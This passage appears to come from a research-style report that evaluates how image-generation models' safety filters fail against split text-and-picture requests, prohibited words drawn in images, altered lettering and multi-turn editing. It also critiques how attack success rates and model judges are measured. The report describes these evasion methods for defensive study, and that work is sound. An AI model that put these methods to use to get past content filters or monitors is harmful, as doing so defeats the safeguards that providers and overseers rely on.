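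Another test suggests that the 46-point difference overstates how much those typed words contribute. When Ye and colleagues removed the typed phrase from all 766 cases and left the two pictures, the high-risk ratio fell only from 62.1% to 51.6%, so GPT Image 2 could often infer the target from the pictures alone. The 8% in the table is much lower, apparently because trying to indicate the target with pictorial cues confused the model more than not indicating it at all. This made the split version look more effective by comparison.

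The researchers also removed the second picture and kept the typed phrase. GPT Image 2 then returned an image 95.8% of the time, but the high-risk ratio was only 8.5%. The typed words in these cases carry very little of the harmful meaning, so a text-only check has almost none of the evidence, while a check of both pictures without the text would have most of it.

The danger persists across different ways of dividing the request. Ye and colleagues divided the same 100 edits between text and picture in six ways, and the high-risk ratio ranged from 32% to 54%. A filter designed to recognise only one of these divisions would miss the others.

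### Why the 100 cases give lower rates

GPT Image 2's high-risk ratio for split requests was 54% in the 100-case experiment and 62.1% on the full set. The difference comes from the mix of categories. The model's ratio ranged from 2% to 87% across categories. The four categories with ratios of at least 78% make up 63% of the full set but only 40% of the smaller experiment, which drew ten cases from each category. Weighting the ten category ratios equally gives 48%, and the observed 54% is within the sampling error of about 7 points.

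The mix cannot explain the larger gap for instructions in the picture, where the ratio was 55.1% on the full set and 27% in the sample. Ye and colleagues do not give category ratios for this version, but the overall ratio implies a lower limit for their average. A ratio of 55.1% means about 422 high-risk images. An equally weighted average of the ten categories would be lowest if 398 of those images filled the three largest categories and the other 24 came from a fourth category with 84 cases. The average would then be (3 + 24/84) / 10, or about 33%. Any realistic distribution would give a higher average, so the observed 27% probably reflects some other difference as well.

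Ye and colleagues describe the instructions in the full set as visual annotations and those in the smaller experiment as readable text, so the two may have been presented differently. If the annotations included marks that helped the model find its target, those marks would have made the instructions easier to follow.

This discrepancy affects how far the 85% figure for GPT Image 2 can be trusted. Replacing a readable instruction in the picture with a split, pictorial one added 7 points on the full set and 27 in the sample. The full set is the better guide because it has more cases and shows the same pattern on four models. But the size of this effect is still uncertain, and for GPT Image 2 it could be considerably larger than the first table suggests.

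### Extracting the written words from the pictures

A provider with a good text classifier might try to extend it to pictures with optical character recognition, software that extracts writing from an image. Ye and colleagues built a guardrail, a separate screening step before generation, that uses this software to extract any writing from the pictures, adds it to the typed words and passes the combined text to a safety classifier.

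When the pictures contained a legible instruction, this guardrail rejected 78.2% of the harmful requests. When the same edits were split and the instruction was pictorial, it rejected 4.1%, or about 31 of 766. Both tests used the same source pictures and intended results. In the second test, there was no writing to extract, so the classifier received little more than a phrase naming part of a picture.

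When a small model that reads images first described the complete request in words, the same classifier rejected 65.0% of the split requests, so the classifier itself was not the main weakness. Some of the 4.1% may even be false alarms. Ye and colleagues measured how often two other defences rejected harmless edits, but they did not run that test on this guardrail, so the false-alarm rate that accompanies its 78.2% is also unknown.

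Adding a classifier that examines each picture separately would not necessarily help, because each picture can be harmless too. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could detect sets of pictures that are harmful only in combination. OpenAI's moderation service, given each set as a single joined image, caught 16.4% of the harmful sets. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 75.6% when it received the pictures separately and 58.5% when they were joined. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94.1%, but it also flagged about a third of the harmless sets. A smaller model that Lv and colleagues trained for the task caught 92.0% and flagged about 10% of the harmless sets.

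Commercial image services do more checking than the text guardrail. GPT Image 2 refused 31.7% of Ye and colleagues' split requests, but only 4.2% when they removed the second picture. The typed words were identical, so the additional refusals must have come from a check on the second picture or on the image the model made from it. Nano Banana Pro refused 23.9% of the split requests, Qwen 8.6% and Seedream 7.8%. GPT Image 2 is the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. For the newer Images 2.5, OpenAI lists a combined analysis of pictures and prompts, which is aimed at this kind of request, but Ye and colleagues did not test that system.

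## Prohibited writing drawn inside an image

A model that refuses to write something in chat may draw the same words on a poster or sign in an image. A filter that checks chat text can't detect the words because they are part of an image file.

Suppose a service forbids instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. If a user asks for the steps in chat, the model refuses, or a filter reads the answer and blocks it. But when the user asks for a classroom poster about paper aeroplanes, the model may write the steps itself and draw them in the picture. The typed request mentions only a poster, and the prohibited text appears only in the picture.

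Folding instructions break this rule in any medium. In other cases, such as the skunk meme, the words and the scene are harmful only in combination. Suppose another rule forbids insulting bakers. The caption "solid as a rock" is praise under a picture of a bridge but an insult under a picture of a loaf. A check that extracts the text from an image and examines it alone could stop the folding instructions, but it would miss the insult because the caption's words are harmless by themselves.

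### Harmless words in a harmless scene

Liu, Lai and colleagues studied the second kind of harm in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2024), which appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2025. They tested nine image models on 1,400 prompts covering hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. Each prompt described a scene and gave the words to appear in it. GPT-4 wrote candidate prompts, and the researchers removed any whose scene or words were unsafe alone. They then kept only the strongest tenth, so the results describe severe cases rather than typical ones.

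Between 7.4% and 69.1% of the pictures were unsafe, depending on the model. These rates are approximate because GPT-4o classified the pictures, and its labels matched human labels on only 74.3% of a sample.

| Model | Parts of the text spelled correctly | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 50.4% | 68.2% |
| OpenDalle | 48.4% | 69.1% |
| DeepFloyd | 37.0% | 59.1% |
| Proteus | 31.4% | 62.9% |
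| Stable Diffusion XL | 18.5% | 44.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 16.4% | 38.2% |
| GlyphControl | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| DALL·E 2 | 4.9% | 25.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 3.3% | 7.4% |

The rates for the two DALL·E models cover only pictures that OpenAI's filters let through. Those filters blocked about 23% of DALL·E 3's pictures, so roughly 52% of all requests to it returned an unsafe picture.

The models that spelled best also produced the most unsafe pictures, and the rankings for spelling and unsafe output are almost identical. Spelling may not be the only reason, since a model that draws letters well probably draws scenes well too, and Safe Latent Diffusion is built to steer away from unsafe content. But Liu and colleagues also found that pictures with correct spelling were unsafe more often than pictures with misspellings.

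To test filters, they added 5,600 harmless prompts, which they made by removing or replacing either the scene or the words. Harmless prompts made up 80% of the test set, so a filter that let everything through would be right 80% of the time. They tried word blocklists, a similarity score, two language models and OpenAI's moderation service, and none was more than 80.3% accurate in any category.

Accuracy is a crude measure here because it combines missed harmful prompts and wrongly flagged harmless ones into one number. GPT-3.5 classified 72.8% of the hate speech prompts correctly. It would get the same score by catching none of the 500 harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 9% of the harmless ones, or by catching all 500 and wrongly flagging 34%. Neither would make a good filter, although the second would at least flag harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

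These filters received the whole request in words, unlike a text check on a split request, but they failed to combine its two halves. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language models could not fully infer from the prompt what the picture would show.

Filters that check the finished images did little better. Q16, the best image classifier overall, beat the baseline of passing everything or blocking everything by 0.3 to 5.1 points. Three online services, Midjourney, Gen-2 and Leonardo.AI, rejected 0% to 11.4% of 44 sampled hate speech prompts.

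### Why better lettering raises the stakes

In 2024, image models' poor spelling limited the harm. DALL·E 3 spelled most accurately of the nine models, but it drew only 8.6% of the complete texts without a mistake. By April 2026, OpenAI was advertising "dense text" as a strength of Images 2.0, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reported gains in non-Latin scripts.

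A picture can now hold a full page of instructions. OpenAI tests its image models on biology and cybersecurity questions. It told Images 2.5 to draw its working and a final answer, then graded the answer by the same criteria it uses for language models. Neither version reached the level of ability that OpenAI classes as "High" risk.

Better lettering helps checks on the finished image as well as the user, because software can read the prohibited writing more easily. But it weakens checks on the prompt, because a model that composes a page of text from a short request writes most of the words itself, so they never appear in the prompt.

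### The same request, answered in text or in a picture

In *TYPO*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how far refusals carry over from text to pictures. They sent 400 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, a Google model that can reply in either form, asking once for text and once for a picture. The model complied with the picture requests more often in all eight categories of harm, by an average of 43.8 percentage points.

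The same model gave both kinds of reply, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap. But the gap may overstate the difference in harm, because Xie and colleagues recorded only whether the model refused or complied. A picture that displayed a harmful request without answering it could count as compliance.

Their main experiment used a stricter standard, which counted a request as successful only if the service returned a picture and GPT-5 rated its content at least 4 out of 5 for severity and practical usefulness. Human reviewers agreed with more than 95% of GPT-5's judgements. The researchers used two sets of harmful requests and compared plain requests with versions that an automated system had reworded.

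| Model | Plain request | Reworded, with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0% | 95–97% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 12–15% | 95–96% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 9–10% | 93–94% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 29–34% | 91–93% |

The columns count different things, because each plain request was tried once, while the automated system could revise a failed request and try again. When Xie and colleagues switched off the repeated revision, the success rate on GPT Image 2 fell from 95% to 62%, so about two-thirds of the rise from zero did not depend on it.

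These services do recognise prohibited text when the user asks for it openly, and GPT Image 2 stopped every plain request. But a keyword filter that the researchers tested let through 95% of the reworded requests, because the typed text contained few of the words it screens for. The image model then supplied the prohibited detail. NeuralTrust makes a similar claim about text in images in its January 2026 report.

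Xie and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 through the developer interface. If OpenAI runs its output monitor there, as it does for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the monitor must have let most of these pictures through.

### Reading the words out of the picture

The obvious remedy is to extract the writing from the finished image with optical character recognition and run a text filter on it. Ye and colleagues' guardrail of this kind had no text to filter in split requests, but here the writing is the prohibited content, so the approach is much more likely to work.

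Some services need this step to apply their existing filters. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers accepts both text and images, but its categories for hate, harassment and advice on illegal acts cover only text. If a developer submits a picture by itself, the service returns a score of zero in these categories, whatever the picture contains. This probably helps explain why it caught so few of Leng and colleagues' hateful picture stories.

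In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured how well the remedy works on single offensive words. They asked five image models to draw these words on ordinary objects such as a sign or a T-shirt, then compared a text-reading check with two classifiers built to recognise unsafe scenes.

| Image model | Text reading and word filter | Stable Diffusion's image filter | Multi-headed image classifier |
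|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.8% | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.4% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| Infinity | 64.8% | 31.2% | 9.7% |
| DeepFloyd | 60.6% | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 49.7% | 27.5% | 6.6% |

The text-reading check outperformed the other checks on every model, and it did best on FLUX, which produces the clearest lettering. Some of the misses on weaker models may be harmless, since a badly garbled word may not offend anyone. But Kumar and colleagues show other misspelled words that got past the filter and that any reader would still recognise.

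These figures are a best case for the text filter. A check of this kind catches a share of harmful pictures equal to

r × c

where r is the share whose writing the software reads well enough, and c is the share of those texts that the filter recognises as harmful. Kumar and colleagues began with 2,954 slurs and kept only the 437 that their filter already scored above 0.9 for toxicity. When they ran the filter on the typed words, it flagged all of them, so c was effectively 1 and the table measures mainly r. If the filter recognised only 80% of prohibited texts, the 90.8% for FLUX would fall to about 73%.

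Real filters make such mistakes. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that its moderation model scores 0.950 for sexual text but 0.790 for hate and 0.747 for illicit advice, where 1 is perfect. The score summarises how well the model avoids both missed cases and false alarms.

Filters that read the text in images can also raise false alarms. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested their company's child-safety filter on 44 pictures whose text determined whether they were safe. It caught all 25 harmful pictures but also flagged 8 of the 19 harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma 2, which examines the image directly, caught 21 and wrongly flagged 14. The sample is too small to rank the two with confidence. The text-reading stage added about 108 milliseconds per picture, much less than the seconds image generation usually takes.

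A provider could instead train the image model not to draw offensive words. Kumar and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 3, and it also damaged harmless writing. A score for matching the requested letters fell from 90 to 60 for harmless words and from 92.6 to 69.1 for offensive ones. The method did better on a measure based on the closest match in the picture, with offensive words changing by about two letters on average and harmless ones by less than one.

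### Altered lettering and other languages

Xie and colleagues tested a text-reading check on GPT Image 2's pictures of instructions. It missed 9% of them when the text had an ordinary layout, almost the same as the miss rate for single words from FLUX. But each of four unusual styles of lettering or layout got past the check more than 60% of the time, and the most successful did so 81% of the time, although people could still read the text. Two image classifiers missed 78% and 95% of the harmful pictures.

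Small lettering should cause similar trouble, because the software has fewer pixels from which to identify each letter.

Both studies used the same free program for reading text, EasyOCR, so their results may reflect that program more than machine reading in general. Large multimodal models can read text in a picture directly and use the surrounding words to work out an unclear word. OpenAI gives some evidence that this works. It tested the monitor for Images 2.0 on 772 pictures containing dangerous biological information and found that the monitor caught harmful content and avoided false alarms about as well as OpenAI's text filters. OpenAI does not give the rates, and the test covered only one subject.

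Writing in other languages is also harder to check, because the reading software must handle the script and the filter must understand the words. Kumar and colleagues tested only English slurs, so their 90.8% can't be assumed to hold for Arabic or Hindi. Image models have become better at drawing other scripts, including the Chinese lettering that older models garbled in Leng and colleagues' tests. A check that works only in English therefore covers less of what these models can write than it did two years ago.

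### When the meaning depends on the scene

Even software that read the text perfectly would miss the insult to the baker, because it would extract "solid as a rock" and the text filter would correctly find nothing wrong with those words. In the formula above, r would be 1 and c would be 0. A filter strict enough to block the phrase here would also block it in the bridge example.

Some safety tools are not designed to detect harm that arises from the interplay of words and scene. Panchal and colleagues quote ShieldGemma 2's developers, who call such harm "beyond the scope of our detector". Panchal and colleagues' own filter addresses part of the problem. It gives a language model the extracted words and a list of objects in the picture, so the model would receive both "solid as a rock" and "bread". But the list leaves out how the objects relate, so it would not show whether the caption referred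 to the loaf or to the stone oven behind it.

Tools that examine the whole picture have improved, but this kind of content is still difficult for them to detect. *SingGuard* (2026) compares safety models on six sets of images without accompanying text, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful images caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The best models scored a perfect 1.0 on violence, but none scored above 0.87 on hateful memes. The top score on a general set of unsafe images was 0.84, and the top scores on the other four sets were all higher than those on hateful memes.

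## How large the gap is, and how it is counted

The failure rates in the studies above range from a few per cent to more than 95%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between services, but much of it comes from the tests, which use different requests and count different outcomes as failures. Researchers can measure how much risk splitting adds only by requesting the same prohibited picture in several ways and scoring every result by the same rule.

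### The same picture requested in four ways

Lee and colleagues built their benchmark for this kind of comparison. They wrote four requests for each of 781 descriptions of prohibited pictures, one per image task: text alone, editing, composition and four rounds of editing. If the prohibited picture were a snowman in a red hat, all four requests would aim at that snowman and differ only in the form of the input. They also wrote three requests for each of 1,226 descriptions of prohibited text, for a total of 6,802 cases across seven tasks.

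Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, drafted the cases, and two experts reviewed each set. They kept a set only if the intended result clearly broke the rule and every request could plausibly lead to it. A third expert settled disagreements.

Three AI models then judged whether each result was harmful, and the researchers averaged their verdicts, giving every category of harm equal weight. The table shows the share of harmful results for two commercial systems and three open ones. The last column covers text answers to text requests from the separate set of text cases.

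| System | Text only | Editing | Composition | Four rounds of editing | Text output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% | – |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% |

Spreading a request over four rounds raised the rate by 4.9 percentage points on GPT-5 and 9.9 on Gemini 2.5. With 781 cases per task, the sampling error on these differences is at most about 5 points, so the rise is clear on Gemini 2.5 but borderline on GPT-5. Composition added 8.4 points on GPT-5 and nothing on Gemini 2.5.

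Gemini's rates for editing and composition may be inflated because Google's Gemini image model also drew the benchmark's starting pictures, and the researchers discarded any case in which it refused to draw one. Its filters had therefore already accepted every starting picture that remained.

By contrast, all eight open models that could edit over several rounds produced fewer harmful pictures from split requests than from direct ones. These models have no filters to get around, so splitting a request mostly gives them more chances to misunderstand it.

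The paper's prose and table differ in places, and the table is safer to quote. Lee and colleagues write that the two commercial systems did markedly worse on composition and multi-turn editing than on conventional tasks such as making an image from text, but Gemini's composition rate was slightly lower than its text-only rate. They describe GPT-5's rates for text output as below 5%, while the table has 6.2%, 5.5% and 12.7% for the three text tasks. They count 14 models in some places and 15 in others, and the table has 15 rows. An appendix lists 862 picture descriptions, but the total of 6,802 is consistent only with 781.

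Part of the gap between GPT-5's 26.4% for pictures and 6.2% for text may come from differences in subject matter. The four image tasks share one set of intended results, but the text tasks have their own, which includes categories the image tasks lack, such as cybersecurity and financial scams. Xie and colleagues sent identical requests for text and for pictures, so their test is better evidence that models refuse pictures less often.

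### Why some studies report much larger gaps

Wang and colleagues tested only requests that the services had refused when asked directly, so their baseline was zero. Their split requests succeeded 27.6% to 62.3% of the time, which can't be compared directly with the smaller rise of 5 to 10 points.

Counting only the requests that failed when made directly can make splitting look more effective, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 direct requests produce 40 prohibited pictures. When the tester splits the same requests, 24 of the 60 that had failed now succeed, but 14 of the 40 that had succeeded now fail because the model loses track of the edits. The success rate rises from 40% to 50%. A study of the same service that kept only the 60 failures would report a rise from 0% to 40%.

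In general, let r be the share of direct requests that fail to produce a harmful picture. Let u be the share of those that succeed when split, and v the share of the successful direct requests that fail when split. Then

change in the overall rate = ru − (1 − r)v

A study that starts from failed requests measures only u, the share of those requests that succeed when split. Lee and colleagues measured the net change in the success rate, which also subtracts requests that succeeded whole but failed when split. For GPT-5, 73.6% of whole requests failed, and splitting raised the success rate by 4.9 percentage points. This means u would be about 7% if no successful request failed when split, and about 43% if all of them did. For Gemini 2.5, the same calculation gives a range from 18% to 96%. The rates Wang and colleagues found could therefore come from services much like these two, so the studies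 do not contradict each other.

The overall change measures what would happen if all users switched from direct requests to split ones. For judging how well a refusal holds up, u is the better measure, because a user whose direct request fails can still try splitting it. On GPT-5, a user who tried both forms of each request would succeed with between 31% and 58% of them. The lower figure assumes that every request that succeeds directly also succeeds when split, and the higher figure assumes that none of them do.

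Selection does not explain every large gap. Ye and colleagues did not require that a service refuse the typed version of an edit, and splitting still raised the high-risk ratio by 19 to 46 points. But they kept only edits that divided cleanly between words and pictures, and the services they tested were newer and probably better at following split instructions.

Test sets can also err in the other direction, by including requests that are not really prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful text prompts that another team had used to compare attacks. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they found one that a model clearly could not answer without violating OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly permitted. Prompts like these make a model look unsafe for answering ordinary questions. They also raise the baseline, which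 leaves less room for splitting to increase it.

A baseline of one attempt can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues sent those 160 prompts, unaltered, to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The other team had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for its best attack method, which had about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repetition could account for most of the attack's apparent advantage. A fair test of split requests would also resend the direct request as many times as the tester tries split versions.

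### Three meanings of attack success rate

Researchers use "attack success rate" for at least three different outcomes:

- The service did not refuse, so the user received some picture.
- The picture was harmful, whether or not it matched the request.
- The picture carried out the request and was seriously harmful.

Ye and colleagues use the term for the first outcome and call the third the high-risk ratio. Lee and colleagues use the term for the second. The choice of outcome can change which service looks safest, as it does in Ye and colleagues' results for split requests. The last two columns give the percentage-point rise from the typed version of the same edits.

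| Model | Not refused | Edit carried out | Carried out and high-risk | Rise in "not refused" | Rise in high-risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 91.4% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 43 | 19 |
| Seedream-5.0-Pro | 92.2% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 37 | 24 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 76.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 36 | 34 |
| GPT Image 2 | 68.3% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 50 | 46 |

Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro did 23 points worse than GPT Image 2 on refusals, but the two were level on harmful edits. Qwen accepted far more requests but failed to carry out about a quarter of the ones it accepted. The measured effect of splitting requests also depends on what is counted, since splitting worsened Qwen's result by 43 points on refusals and 19 on harmful edits.

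Both measures are valid. The refusal count shows how often the safeguards missed a request, including requests that the model then failed to carry out properly. Those requests may succeed when the next version edits better. But the refusal count also counts a harmless substitute as a failure. The high-risk ratio is closer to the harm a user can cause today.

The same distinction matters in Lee and colleagues' results. Besides the rate of harmful pictures, they report an average risk rating, in which a refusal scores 0, a harmless picture 1, and a harmful one 2 or 3. The two figures together limit how many requests GPT-5 can have accepted, because

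average rating = share accepted + (harmful share × a number between 1 and 2)

For text-only requests, GPT-5's average rating was 0.78 and its harmful share 26.4%, so it must have accepted between 25% and 52% of them. For composition, the figures were 1.27 and 34.8%, so it must have accepted between 57% and 92%. The harmful share rose by only 8 points, but refusals fell by more. Many of the additional pictures were presumably harmless because the model had not combined the inputs as intended. If so, a more capable model with the same filters would produce harmful pictures from more of these requests.

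### How much the judges matter

People rarely check every picture in these studies, because there are too many. Lee and colleagues had three people rate a sample and compared their scores with those of the three model judges. The correlation was 0.962, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That figure compares 20 averages, each for one system on one task. It shows that the judges ranked these combinations much as people did, but it does not measure how often they agreed on individual pictures. A correlation also does not capture differences in strictness. On the scale from 0 to 3, people gave Gemini's text answers an average of 1.69, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.18 to 1.75.

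The judge's strictness affects the absolute rates most. GPT-5's rate for text output was 2.1% when judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.2% by Qwen2.5-VL and 12.3% by GPT-5 Nano. The effect of splitting also varied between judges. The next table shows how many percentage points each form of request added to the text-only rate.

| Judge | GPT-5, four rounds | GPT-5, composition | Gemini 2.5, four rounds | Gemini 2.5, composition |
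|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.8 | +7.4 | +11.6 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | +2.8 | +14.1 | +9.4 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +5.1 | +3.8 | +8.7 | −0.3 |

All three judges found that multi-turn editing made both systems worse. For composition on Gemini 2.5, they disagreed about whether the system got better or worse, so the average of no change is uncertain.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain how a judge can create a gap where none exists. If the true share of harmful results is p, and the judge correctly flags a share t of the harmful results and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

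measured rate = tp + f(1 − p)

Suppose two systems each produce harmful results half the time. If a judge flags 90% of the harmful results and 30% of the harmless ones from the first system (t = 0.90, f = 0.30), the measured rate of harmful results would be 60%. If the same judge flags 76% of the harmful results and 16% of the harmless ones from the second (t = 0.76, f = 0.16), the measured rate would be 46%. The systems would appear to differ by 14 points, even though the judge classifies 80% of the results from each correctly.

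The same thing could happen between two forms of request to one system. When judging the text-only task, a model receives one picture and its description. For multi-turn editing it receives four pictures and four instructions, which might make it more likely to label a picture harmful. If this raised its false alarm rate by about 7 points, that would account for all of GPT-5's 4.9-point rise. The human ratings make this less likely but don't rule it out. People also gave GPT-5's pictures a higher average rating after four rounds than from text alone, but only by 0.11 on the 0 to 3 scale, from a sample of about 150 pictures per task. Their rating for composition was 0.55 higher.

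Other studies show similar differences between judges. Ye and colleagues' main judge came within a point of the human high-risk ratio on a sample of pictures, but three other models overestimated it by 6 to 14 points on the same sample. On individual pictures, the main judge's agreement with people was 0.805, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules for interpreting a judge's reply can also affect the results. Wang and colleagues' automated scoring counted GPT-4's refusal to assess a picture as a verdict that the picture was harmful.

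### Direct requests to Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5

The baseline is already high in tests of direct requests. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the image models Nano Banana Pro, from Google, and Seedream 4.5, from ByteDance, in January. Their three image tests used different prompts and judges, but all relied on text prompts alone, with no reference pictures or rounds of editing.

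| Test | Nano Banana Pro, harmful | Seedream 4.5, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 315 openly harmful prompts | 40% or 48% | 52% or 60% |
| Prompts from two published attack methods, worst case | 27.7% | 38.3% |
| Prompts based on Chinese regulations | 28.0% | 32.5% |

The first row has two values because the report's summary and detailed section give different rates of safe results. The summary gives 60% for Nano Banana Pro and 48% for Seedream, while the detailed section gives 52% and 40%. The table subtracts each rate from 100%.

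It is reasonable to compare the two models within a row of the table, but not one model across rows, because each failure rate depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model. The openly harmful prompts covered eight categories, the prompts built to defeat the safeguards covered only three, and a different model judged each set. The lower rates for the attack prompts therefore don't show that such prompts are less likely to produce harmful pictures. The rate also depended heavily on the attack method. One of the two methods produced harmful pictures from Nano Banana Pro 3% of the time, and the other 27.7%.

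Even within a row, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues rank the models under attack by a "safe" score, which is 54.0% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.7% for Seedream. In this test, unlike the first, a refusal does not count as safe. They also take the lowest refusal rate and the lowest safe rate separately across attack methods, so a model's reported rates need not add up to 100%. Seedream's add up to only 70%. Under the stronger attack method, 61.7% of requests to Seedream ended without a harmful picture, compared with 72.3% for Nano Banana Pro. The 34-point gap in the ranking therefore corresponds to a gap of about 11 points in the rate of harmful pictures.

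Hateful content accounts for all of that remaining gap. Seedream produced harmful images for 84% of the hate prompts, compared with 33% for Nano Banana Pro. Seedream produced them less often than Nano Banana Pro for nudity (12% against 25%) and violence (19% against 25%), so a provider choosing between the two would learn more from the category rates than from the average.

Ma and colleagues caution that their results apply to the models only as they were at the time of testing. Providers can change a filter overnight without renaming the model, and both companies have since released newer image models. For the same reason, a test of split requests needs a fresh set of direct requests sent in the same week and through the same interface. Otherwise, a filter update could look like an effect of splitting.

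### Single messages and conversations with text models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) made a larger, text-only comparison of single requests and conversations. They tested 15 commercial language models for the technology company Cisco, sending each one 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attempts across all the models in conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection.

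| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The rise of 55 points for Gemini 3 Pro is far larger than anything in Lee and colleagues' image results, but the two studies measure different things. Conley and Chang used separate sets of tests for single prompts and conversations, so the intended result was not held constant. They also chose prompts partly for their high success rates and included deliberately difficult ones. The fall for all three Amazon models may therefore mean that the single prompts happened to suit those models' weaknesses, rather than that conversation made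 the models safer. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and tested models without the filters that a finished product might add.

Their rates are also per attempt, and the average conversation contained about 4.8 attempts. For GPT-5.4, a 24.7% success rate per attempt would mean at least one success in about 74% of conversations if attempts were independent. The real share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the same conversations.

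Turning on reasoning halved Grok's failure rate in conversations. Image services now offer similar settings, such as the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0, so a published failure rate is hard to interpret unless the testers state which mode they used.

The text results suggest one reason the image figures may be too low. The attacker in Cisco's conversations could change its approach after a refusal, whereas Lee and colleagues wrote all four editing instructions in advance. A real user can look at each picture before choosing the next request and correct an edit that went wrong. The rises of 5 and 10 points therefore measure what a fixed script achieves, and a user who adapts would probably do better.

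## Whether a model that infers the request also judges it

An image model has to work out what a split request means before it can draw the result. Suppose a service forbids pictures of an owl riding a bicycle, and a user supplies a photograph of an owl, another of a bicycle and an instruction to combine them. If the model draws the owl riding the bicycle, the system had the information needed to refuse, even if no check received it.

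This supports two opposite predictions. One is that better inference makes a model more vulnerable, because it can piece together requests that a weaker model would misunderstand. Lee and colleagues warn that the risks of combining harmless inputs tend to grow as models understand them better. The other prediction is that better inference makes a model safer, because it can recognise what it is about to draw. Ma and colleagues explain the strong safety results of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 this way, suggesting that its constraints work at the level of meaning and reasoning.

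Both effects can occur at once. Let a be the share of prohibited requests that a model can understand and draw, and s the share of those that it stops. Then

harmful rate = a(1 − s)

If a weaker model understands 40% of requests and stops none of them, a stronger model that understands 80% has to stop more than half of those to be safer overall.

### Whether the inference leaves anything to check

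Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, used harmless puzzles to test whether image models reason before they draw. In one prompt, they asked for as many erasers as the answer to 3 − 2. In others, they gave a chain of rules, for example that the letter A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and asked for the animal that A represents.

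Four open models solved between 2% and 5% of the puzzles on average. When one of them, BAGEL, wrote out its reasoning first, its average rose from 3% to 51%. *RealUnify* (2025), another benchmark, similarly reports that unified models struggle to apply their understanding to what they generate.

Written reasoning can therefore raise both a and s. If a model's ability to piece together prohibited requests grew as much as BAGEL's score did, the model would have to stop about 94% of the requests it understood to stay as safe as before. But the model also writes out its conclusion before it draws anything, and that text could be checked.

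Models may not keep producing that written evidence. Niu and colleagues had BAGEL solve puzzles with written reasoning, then trained it on only the prompts and the successful pictures. Without written reasoning, its success rate on the simplest sums rose from 7% to 29%. A model trained this way can infer more while writing less reasoning for a check to read.

Models can also draw things that they cannot describe accurately. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT with GPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. About 6% of the details in the drawings were wrong, compared with 45% in the descriptions. The researchers then trained two open models to draw portraits of invented people from their names. Both learned to draw the faces accurately, but their answers about features such as hair colour were barely better than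 guesses.

In a third experiment, Aerni and colleagues trained an open model to refuse pictures of one subject. It refused 89% of requests that named the subject in ordinary words, but only 24% of those that used an unfamiliar expression for it. The figures varied considerably between training runs, and the researchers had taught the model the unfamiliar expression beforehand, but the result shows how a model can still be able to draw something after learning to refuse the usual words for it.

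These experiments suggest that a model's account of a picture it has not yet drawn may be unreliable. They tested what models could say from memory, so they don't show that a model would misjudge a finished picture it was shown.

Some of what a model learns about harm from text carries over to pictures. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes "refusal directions", patterns in a model's internal values that indicate how close the model is to refusing. Patterns found using only text also helped to identify harmful requests that included pictures. However, adding a picture can shift these values towards refusal whatever it shows, so a check that used them directly would also block harmless requests.

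### A model's verdict on its own output

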